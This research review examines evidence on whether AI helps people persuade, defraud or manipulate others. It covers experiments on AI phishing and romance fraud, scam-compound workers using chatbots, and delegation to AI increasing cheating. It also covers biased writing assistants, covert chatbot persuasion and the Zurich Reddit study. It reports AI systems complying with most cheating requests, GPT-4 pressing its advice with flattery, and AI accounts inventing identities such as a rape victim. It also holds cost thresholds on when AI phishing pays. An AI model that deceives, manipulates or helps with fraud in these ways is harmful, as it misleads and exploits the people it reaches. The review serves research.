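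*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its security training. Some received a generic email written by either AI or a person. Others received one that AI had tailored using public information about them. A senior security researcher wrote tailored emails to another 100 people, using the same kind of information.

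The paper reports that personalised emails had 2.74 times the click rate of generic ones. This matches 10.8% divided by 3.9%, but the 10.8% includes the human expert's tailored emails, so the ratio isn't purely a result of AI. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, gives a ratio of 2.4. This matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, the reported click rates for AI's tailored emails and the generic email written by a person.

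Both ratios also compare different kinds of recipients. The researchers could tailor emails only to people with information about them online, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to another group of 600 randomly chosen people who did have information online, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails, so its figure for AI's tailored emails is slightly above the paper's 10.0%, which is a share of emails sent.

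| Recipients and email | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No public information, generic email | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Public information, generic email | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Public information, tailored email | 10.4% | 24.2% |

Among people about whom public information was available, AI's tailored emails had a click rate 3.6 percentage points higher than its generic one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.8). Their click rate was about 1.8 times that of the two generic emails combined. Personalisation therefore helped, but by less than the published ratios suggest.

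The human expert gained far more from personalisation. The expert had only seven minutes to research and write each email, but beat the AI by 14 points (5 to 22). An equally skilled fraudster who had this AI write the emails would have fooled fewer than half as many people per email. But one expert wrote all the human emails, so the result may not apply to other experts.

The generic emails are weak evidence about whether AI or people write better. There was only one written by AI and one by a person, and they were on different subjects. The human-written one also resembled messages from the university's previous training, so employees may have recognised it.

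The two phishing experiments are compatible, even though AI tied with experts in one and lost to them in the other. A 14-point lead for the experts would be well within the smaller study's margin of error. The German study used fairly small models that the researchers could run on their own hardware, so newer or larger models might have done better. A strength of the German study is that it tested people at work, but they knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful.

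Having more information about a target didn't make the AI more successful. Its tailored emails fooled 12.7% of the people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% of those with the longest. Its generic email did almost as well with the longest-profile group, fooling 5.6%. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI used fewer concrete details when it had a long profile. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unwanted emails.

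### Fewer successes per email, more per hour

The AI could still fool more people in the same time. The expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, 24 of which got a click. The AI took about 45 seconds per email on one graphics processor, so it could write about 930 in that time. At a click rate of 10.4%, those would produce about 96 clicks, four times the expert's total.

The AI's emails cost about $0.03 each. If the expert earns $30 an hour, each of the expert's emails costs $3.50. The cost per click is then about $0.29 for the AI and $14 for the expert. These figures leave out the cost of building the system, but that cost matters less as the number of emails grows.

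Whether a fraudster should prefer the cheaper method depends on how much each success is worth. If a success is worth *v*, an attempt costs *c* and the probability of success is *p*, the expected profit from one attempt is *pv* − *c*. With a fixed list of targets and enough time to write to them all, AI is more profitable than the expert when

*v* < (*c<sub>h</sub>* − *c<sub>a</sub>*) / (*p<sub>h</sub>* − *p<sub>a</sub>*),

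where *h* stands for the human expert and *a* for the AI. With the figures above, the threshold is 3.47 / 0.139, or about $25 per click. Below that, the saving in wages outweighs the lost clicks. Above it, the expert earns more, unless there are more targets than the expert has time to write to.

Most clicks don't lead to a theft, so the average click may be worth much less than a successful fraud. AI should therefore be most attractive for mass fraud, where each target is worth little, and least attractive for fraud against a carefully chosen target who controls a large sum.

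*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* estimates that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Phishing messages from AI and human experts had the same click rate in that study, so any advantage over hiring experts would have to come from lower costs. The estimate is a calculation, not a measurement of what criminals earned.

Cheaper phishing could also let scammers target new people. Someone who could previously afford to research only a company's directors could now send tailored emails to everyone who works there.

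### A week of building trust

Romance fraudsters gain someone's affection or friendship, then push them to put money into a fake investment. The relationship can last for weeks or months. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could build the victim's trust.

Participants texted two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a person. Both tried to build a platonic friendship and, on the last day, asked the participant to install a harmless app.

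Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 completed the study. They complied with the AI's request 46% of the time and with the human's 18% of the time. They sent most of their messages to the AI, and some described it as a good listener. They also reported trusting the AI more than the human, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

About 10 people complied with the AI and about 4 with the human. Because everyone talked to both partners, the strength of this result depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would do so about 18% of the time. The evidence that AI gained more trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gained more compliance.

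The AI partner also recommended a productivity app while the human partner recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may just have found the AI's app more useful. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, especially for people who had joined a university study.

Gressel and colleagues recruited the human partners from a university, and the partners took part as one of their work duties. They had six hours of training, while professional fraudsters may have months of practice. The study is therefore better evidence of what a beginner could gain by delegating the conversation to AI than of what an experienced fraudster could. It doesn't test AI writing help or coaching, because none of the human partners had AI.

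### How fraud workers use AI

Interviews with people from fraud operations in Southeast Asia suggest that these operations use AI more often to help with writing than to take over the work entirely. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, including 115 low-level workers, most of whom were survivors of human trafficking. From late 2024, they asked 34 insiders about AI.

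All 34 insiders said that people in their operations used ChatGPT every day. The workers mostly used it to polish messages, translate them or draft replies, then copied the results into the chat. Trials in which one worker used AI to talk to several targets at once were less common. None reported an operation that had automated the whole fraud, or even the whole trust-building stage.

Daily use shows that workers or their managers find AI useful, but not how many more people it helps them deceive. The researchers recruited the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so this group may not represent the industry as a whole.

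Translation is probably the most obvious way AI helps these workers. Someone who can't write Spanish has almost no chance of befriending a target who speaks only Spanish, so AI greatly increases their success by letting them reach a new group of targets. A fraudster who already writes Spanish well would gain much less from it.

Tests that ask AI models for help with crime may miss this kind of benefit. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the AI Security Institute, scored more than 20,000 responses from 14 models to requests involving romance fraud, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. The imagined users included unskilled people, skilled people and organised groups. About 88.5% of responses scored low for material someone could use directly in a fraud. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist knowledge, and almost all of those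 came from freely available models with weakened or missing safeguards.

Those results are compatible with the interviews, because a request to translate or polish a friendly message needn't mention fraud. The institute also didn't compare real offenders with and without AI. Its scores measure how useful the text seemed, and a fraudster could fail with useful text or succeed with ordinary text.

### Who still does the persuading

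Cost has also slowed the shift to full automation. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI system to hold the conversations. A comparison based on ordinary wages, such as the one for the phishing expert, would therefore overstate how much these operations could save. They could hand more of the work to AI as it becomes cheaper, or if police raids make large workplaces riskier.

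If it does, low-level workers would probably be the first to lose their jobs. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. Replacing them with AI could let an operation reach many more people without hiring anyone. Many of the current workers are coerced, so the number of people willing to commit fraud hasn't been the only limit on the size of these operations.

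Senior specialists take over when it is time to get the money. By then, the operation may have spent weeks on a target, and victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. At those amounts, even a slightly lower chance of success would cost more than the specialist's time. Insiders consistently said that this stage was too important to leave to AI, even in operations that used it for everyday messages.

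## Does using AI make people readier to mislead, or change their own views?

People cheat more when an AI does the cheating for them, and a biased writing tool can shift its users' opinions. Either effect could increase manipulation without making any single message more convincing. But the cheating experiments didn't involve persuading anyone. In another experiment, where people could send each other promises written by ChatGPT, they kept those promises as often as ones they wrote themselves.

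### Leaving the cheating to a program

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die on a screen and paid them one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to report through a simple program, and the researchers varied how precisely they had to instruct it. One group specified which number the program should report for each possible roll. Another trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. A third group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment, with 801 people, using the program was optional, and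 about half of those given the choice used it.

The two experiments gave similar results. The table shows roughly how many people were honest, and how many would have counted as honest if everyone had chosen at random.

| How people reported the rolls | Honest | Honest if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | Almost none |
| By giving the program exact rules | 75% | Almost none |
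| By choosing example reports | 50% | 33% |
| By setting the dial | 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make people feel less guilty about cheating, because people who turn a dial towards profit never have to state the lie explicitly. This is plausible, but the groups also had different options. Six of the seven dial positions counted as cheating, including the one next to full accuracy, so someone who turned the dial without much thought would probably be classed as cheating.

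Comparing exact rules with self-reporting avoids this problem, because both groups had to name the numbers. Honesty still fell, from 95% with self-reporting to 75% with exact rules, which the researchers hadn't predicted. So delegation seems to have increased cheating even when people had to state the lie, but it is harder to tell how much vague instructions added.

### Asking a chatbot to cheat

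People usually give chatbots instructions in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for both a chatbot and a human helper. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the chatbot and those for the human. Some people only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who told the AI to do what was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

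Another experiment taxed people's earnings and gave the money to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a human helper to declare 85.0% of their income and a chatbot to declare 82.9%. People who write their instructions in words therefore seem to ask an AI for at most slightly more dishonesty than they ask of a person.

Human and AI helpers differed much more in how often they obeyed. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by following instructions. AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

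The researchers then tested three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting this task was dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die task, any of the messages usually stopped GPT-4 from cheating. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the request.

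Someone who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban. A company could add it automatically, but would need to know which kind of dishonesty to forbid. The compliance rates come from models tested in January 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

#### Cheating and manipulation

The experiments measure willingness to cheat, but manipulation also requires a target who falls for it. In the die-roll task, the payment depended only on the number reported, so cheats didn't need to persuade anyone or exploit anyone's fears. In the tax task, cheating meant the Red Cross received less money, but nobody at the charity had to believe a false story.

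People may also be less willing to deceive someone they know than to cheat a researcher out of a few cents. A tenant who would turn the dial to "maximize profit" in an experiment might still refuse to let an AI agent lie to her landlord about having a sick child.

But if she tells the agent only to get her a new boiler by the end of the month, she has set a goal and left the method open, much like the people with the dial. She might benefit from a lie that she would never have written herself. To test whether this happens, researchers could pay people for persuading a target, requiring some to approve each claim and letting others just set a goal.

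### Promises written by ChatGPT

In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) studied messages between people who could exploit each other. In their game, the target could end the round with £1.25 for each player or trust the persuader. A trusted persuader could either keep £3.50 and leave the target with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die, which gave the target £3 unless it landed on one. A target who received nothing couldn't tell whether the persuader had cheated or the die had landed on one.

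The study had 1,082 participants. In the first group, the players couldn't communicate. In the second, persuaders could write to their targets first, and in the third, they could also send one of five ChatGPT-written promises to roll. Targets in the third group knew about this option.

| | No messages | Own messages | Own messages or ChatGPT's promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaders who promised to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
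| Targets who trusted a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| Promises that persuaders kept | – | 79% | 78% |
| All persuaders who chose to roll | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| All targets who trusted | 42% | 56% | 51% |

Almost nine in ten promises in the third group came from ChatGPT, and persuaders kept them as often as their own. This went against what Bogliacino and colleagues had expected, which was that untrustworthy people would prefer ChatGPT's promises because breaking a promise someone else wrote might cause less guilt. The researchers also say that people believed AI promises less, but with this many players, the difference between 62% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

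AI may still have led to more broken promises, because it made promising easier. From the paper's figures, about 12% of persuaders who had to write their own messages made a promise and broke it, compared with 18% of those who could use messages from ChatGPT. This difference could be due to chance. But the share who chose not to roll was lower among those who could use ChatGPT's messages (24% versus 34%), so their targets were, if anything, safer.

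The option to send a ready-made promise may also have hurt persuaders who sent nothing. When persuaders had this option but stayed silent, only 9 of 32 targets trusted them, perhaps because silence looked more suspicious when a promise took one click.

This is closer to manipulation than the die task, because a false promise works only if the target believes it. But the AI offered only promises to cooperate, and no chatbot helped anyone invent an excuse or a false story. Trust may suffer more when AI also makes the decisions. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions in similar games. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people behaved normally when they weren't sure whether AI was involved, so a dishonest user could avoid this loss of trust by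 hiding the AI.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

AI can also change what the persuader believes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest used a GPT-3-based assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media was good or that it was bad.

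People who wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured or criticised it were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. The assistants also changed the writers' own opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On average, the favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations towards that view, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 away from it.

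The writers wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they weren't just accepting everything to finish quickly. Yet most thought the assistant's suggestions were balanced, and even among those who disagreed with it, only 30% noticed the slant.

Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that shift is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the 2023 effect.

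In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests, some read a list of its arguments before writing, and others had no help. The assistant changed opinions more than the list did, so its effect probably didn't come only from new information. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of its users who accepted none of its suggestions. These users aren't a random group, because they chose to reject the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, these users probably started further from the assistant's view, which makes their apparent shift more striking.

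The second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone didn't change their opinions. Telling participants about the assistant's bias, either before or immediately after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the change may not have lasted.

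#### Why knowing about the bias may not help

People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or change their opinions to match it. Writing about one side might also make its arguments easier to remember. The experiments didn't distinguish between these explanations, but a warning wouldn't necessarily stop any of these processes.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, suggests that the timing of AI help matters. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on those suggestions. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

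According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. That may protect his opinions, but the final message may still not reflect them. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer had people write a message first and then showed them a more positive or more negative revision by ChatGPT. The revisions still substantially influenced what people wrote. In Röttger and colleagues' study, people also wrote their own paragraphs first, and many still preferred an AI version that made them seem more extreme.

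AI suggestions don't always sway users, though. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed findings on whether a model's bias passes to its users. In one study it cites, people's stories still leaned towards stereotypes when the AI suggested single words that went against those stereotypes.

The Cornell assistants were also deliberately biased, and that bias could oppose the writer's view. A persuader usually asks AI to argue for something they already believe, so its suggestions would be more likely to strengthen that belief than to reverse it, though the experiments didn't test this. For example, a tenant who thinks her landlord is a little slow might become convinced that he is negligent after a chatbot helps her write three angry letters.

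### Consultants who questioned the AI

Checking the AI's work may not protect users if the AI responds by defending its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. In many of the 4,339 prompts the researchers examined, the consultants asked the model to explain or justify its advice.

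When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more figures and arguments for the same conclusion. If they persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be open, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of logical arguments, attempts to build rapport and claims about its credibility.

These replies show that the model tried to persuade the consultants, but not how often it succeeded, and Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation. Defending an answer isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a justification should expect reasons. Downes questions whether the business problem had a correct answer, and points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. The quiz experiments are stronger evidence that a model can talk people out of a correct answer, because the researchers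 knew which answers were right.

The study suggests that asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor way to check a claim. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat or having a separate AI criticise the chatbot's answer.

### Sincere users with a slanted case

A user whose views have shifted may spread a slanted case without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose the charity volunteer at first thinks her neighbour ought to know about the overheads, but her writing assistant keeps suggesting sentences about restored sight and never mentions costs. By the end, she sincerely believes the overheads are a distraction, and she sends the message that gives only the £40 price of an operation.

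On Noggle's account, sending that message would have been manipulative before she used the assistant, but it isn't now, because she no longer thinks she is leaving out anything relevant. On the hidden-influence account, it is manipulative either way. For those who think recklessness is enough to make a message manipulative, it depends on whether she should have questioned the assistant's suggestions.

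Research on AI agents faces the same problem. *Trilemma* (2026) defines attempted deception as systematically trying to make another agent believe something false, whatever the deceiver intends. It acknowledges that an agent that has reasoned itself into a false belief is a weaker example of deception in the strict philosophical sense, but argues that the agent's actions have just as much impact.

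Believing a case might make a person better at arguing for it. In the quiz study by Jones and colleagues, people argued for false answers more successfully when they had chosen those answers themselves. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the questions or the people could explain the gap. But if conviction helps, an AI that persuades its user could make that user better at misleading others, even in a phone call without the AI.

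This also affects how researchers should measure differential uplift. If they wait until people have used AI to ask whether they meant to mislead, some who would have said yes beforehand may honestly say no. Manipulation would then appear to fall, even if the messages and their effects on targets stayed the same. Researchers could detect this by recording, before persuaders open the tool, what they believe and which facts they think the target needs.

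## Do the effects seen in experiments appear in everyday life?

AI readily changes minds when researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation, but there are few signs that it does so in ordinary political life. The clearest real-world effects appear where the targets already had a reason to read and respond, such as companies handling consumer complaints, employees checking their work email, and members of a forum who ask others to challenge their views.

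Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies of AI persuasion measure changes in attitude under "enforced exposure". These studies therefore can't show how often people would listen if they had a choice.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

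Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, that is equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The participants weren't unusually hard to persuade, since the open conversation had about the same effect as the chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested on college fees in 2025.

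The hidden effect might be zero. If the three groups were the same size and the analysis didn't use participants' earlier opinions, the effect's 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Even the top of that range is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This reasoning applies best to influence by whoever controls the chatbot, such as the company that runs it, and much less well to a tenant who sends her landlord an AI-written letter. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps people persuade others.

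### Little exposure or weak arguments?

The hidden arguments may have had little effect because they were unconvincing, or because people rarely discussed the policy with the chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails gives it few chances to bring up economics. If the chatbot affected only people who discussed the policy with it, its average effect on them was 0.034 divided by the share who did. The table shows this effect for four hypothetical shares.

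| Share of users who discussed the policy | Effect on those users, in standard deviations | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

The hidden arguments were almost as persuasive as the open conversation if only one user in ten discussed the policy, but very weak if everyone did.

Concealment probably explains some of the gap. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot labelled such products and participants knew it would promote some of them. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, 40.7% did, a fall of about a quarter. The persuasive effect fell by a larger proportion, because some people would have chosen a sponsored product anyway.

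Fading may explain more of the difference. The open conversation came at the end of Kalla's experiment, while the effect of a hidden argument from the first week had almost two months to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that 57% remained after five weeks.

If hiding the arguments cut their effect by a quarter and 60% of the rest faded, an effect of 0.36 would fall to about 0.11, which is still three times what Kalla found. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different subjects and kinds of conversation, but it suggests that people didn't discuss the policy much.

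If the main problem was too little exposure, a chatbot that raised the subject more often might change more minds, although its users would also be more likely to notice. If the arguments were weak, repeating them would help less.

### Getting people to listen

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their time, may not hold their views strongly and tend to trust the AI by default.

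Evidence from political campaigns supports the point about attention. Tadepalli reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections got replies to its AI text messages from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 34 people for every 10,000 targeted. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns used such messages partly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in the journal *Science*, reports a lower rate, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to chat with an AI about politics.

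Human canvassers also struggle to get attention, but less so. Labour Council's *Persuasive Canvassing Training* (2026), a Canadian guide for campaigners, tells them to expect one door in five to open and one phone call in ten to be answered. Suppose an AI moves everyone who replies by 13 points and a canvasser moves everyone who opens the door by 7, as in the 2026 experiments with paid targets. A thousand texts would get 17 replies and produce 17 × 13 = 221 points of total movement, while a thousand door knocks would reach 200 people and produce 200 × 7 = 1,400. The canvasser would have more than six times the effect per attempt, despite being much less persuasive in each conversation.

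Both totals are too high, since many people who reply or open the door won't stay for a full conversation. AI can also send a thousand texts in the time a canvasser takes to knock on a few doors. Simon cites Chen and colleagues, who include the cost of reaching people and estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would cut a campaign's costs by about a quarter to a half, a useful saving but far smaller than one might expect from the low price of AI text.

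Keeping people's attention seems easier once they start talking to an AI. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they continued for seven turns on average. A persuader whose target is already willing to talk has therefore overcome much of the problem campaigns face.

Tadepalli also looks for effects in election results. Republicans bought about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated adverts, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence against an effect, because many other things affect elections and polls, and Republicans might have done worse without the adverts. The experiments tested conversations and written arguments, so they don't imply that an advert made with AI will work better than one made without it.

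Foreign propaganda has shown few signs of success either. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on covert influence scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread. According to Tadepalli, many campaigns used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives this apparent lack of real-world influence more weight than the experiments. His best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability is between a typical person's and a typical professional's. This could be true even if AI beats professionals at the narrower task of changing a willing listener's mind.

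### Effects that would be hard to see

AI persuasion may have more effects than are visible. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and clumsy ones may be easier to detect than successful ones. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen effective AI persuasion online, but people often don't notice it. In the shopping experiment, when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, fewer than one in ten participants detected its influence.

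Chatbots can also give different answers to different people, so a researcher who asks from a new account would miss any answers that depend on what the chatbot remembers about a user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton University researchers designed to address this problem and ran in the last days before the midterms. They had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. The audit measures what ChatGPT tells people, but finding out whether that changes their votes takes another study.

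Small effects could still matter if they reached enough people. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots. If chatbots moved all those users by 1 point in the same direction, opinion among all adults would move by about half a point, enough to decide a very close election. A simple experiment would need about 77,000 people in each group to bring the margin of error on a yes-or-no question down to half a point, while Kalla's experiment had 3,160 people in total.

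However, to move opinion that way, someone would have to control chatbots that half the population uses. Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of a policy would tend to cancel out across a population. Someone trying to win an election would have to push everyone in one direction, which might be easier for outsiders to detect.

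Small effects might also add up over time. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that nudges such as selective facts can compound into substantial influence. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites evidence that repetition affects what people believe, as well as long-term media research, including a study of tabloid campaigns and hostility to the European Union in England. Kalla found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved little, which is evidence against effects adding up quickly but can't rule out a larger effect over several years.

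*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that for serious crimes such as terrorism, persuading even a small share of people could be disastrous, and that an attempt that seems to fail may still leave someone with doubts. This is a good reason to worry about rare harms, but it isn't evidence that AI has already caused them.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich reported much larger effects on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users who change their mind, even partly, can award the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments under 1,061 posts.

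For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The table shows the results from their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
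|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI that also had a profile of the user, guessed from old posts | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| People | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers claimed that AI had surpassed every known benchmark of human persuasiveness. By their count, the AI with user profiles had a higher success rate than 99% of regular commenters and 98% of the experts among them, who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

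#### Why people condemned it

The forum's members hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with AI. According to Linch, the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who answered these comments may have offered sympathy, or changed their minds on a painful subject, because of invented experiences.

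The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study and that one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. If so, a researcher read the false life stories and allowed them to be posted. The team planned to tell the forum about the experiment only after it ended, and abandoned the study after a backlash.

#### What the result is worth

The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of AI. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. The human figure also includes every direct reply, including hasty ones, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts is fairer, but the experts also chose which posts to answer.

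The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had later been deleted. If the three AI groups were equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the AI had failed on every deleted post, its success rate across all 1,061 would have been 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The missing posts make the size of the AI's lead uncertain, but probably don't account for all of it.

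A delta is also an unusual measure of persuasion, because it can mark a small concession and the forum encourages people to award one when they reconsider. The posters were unpaid, which makes the setting more realistic than a survey, but they had asked for counterarguments, so we can infer little from the result about how persuasive AI would be to someone who wants to be left alone.

Linch condemns the study as unethical but thinks its dishonesty makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. That is a fair reason to treat the study as evidence of what a dishonest user can achieve. But no version of the AI was required to be honest, so the experiment can't show whether the invented life stories helped, or whether an honest user would have done as well.

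### Persuading someone you know

None of these studies tested what happens when people use AI to write to someone they know, where getting attention is much less of a problem. The tenant's landlord will probably read her letter, and the charity volunteer's neighbour will probably open the door. In this respect, paid participants in an experiment are more like the landlord than like a voter who ignores a campaign's texts.

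A single letter can also persuade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI message. From these figures, the message alone must have moved readers by about 7 points. But much of AI's persuasive power comes from supplying facts, and the landlord already knows how often the boiler has failed. AI might help the tenant more by finding a housing rule the landlord hasn't heard of.

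AI may lose another advantage when a friend sends its words as their own. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI.

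The volunteer's neighbour might therefore argue with a message that she would have accepted from a chatbot. This difference can't explain all of AI's success in experiments, since AI also beat professional canvassers when targets didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. But a person who copies a chatbot's arguments may not get the same results.

The evidence on personal data is also a poor guide to close relationships. On Reddit, giving the AI a user's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. But a friend or relative could tell the AI which argument the target has already rejected, whose opinion they respect or what they still feel guilty about. This knowledge could help an honest persuader answer a real worry or a manipulator find a weakness.

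## Can AI tools help honest persuaders without helping manipulators?

Researchers haven't yet found a safeguard that clearly holds back manipulators while leaving honest persuaders free to use AI. Most safeguards depend on a message's wording, its subject or a label attached to it, none of which reveals the persuader's aim. Telling targets which belief an AI was promoting had the largest effect, halving the AI's influence in one experiment. But such a notice would also weaken an honest campaign that used it, and a dishonest campaign could leave it out.

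### Warning the writer

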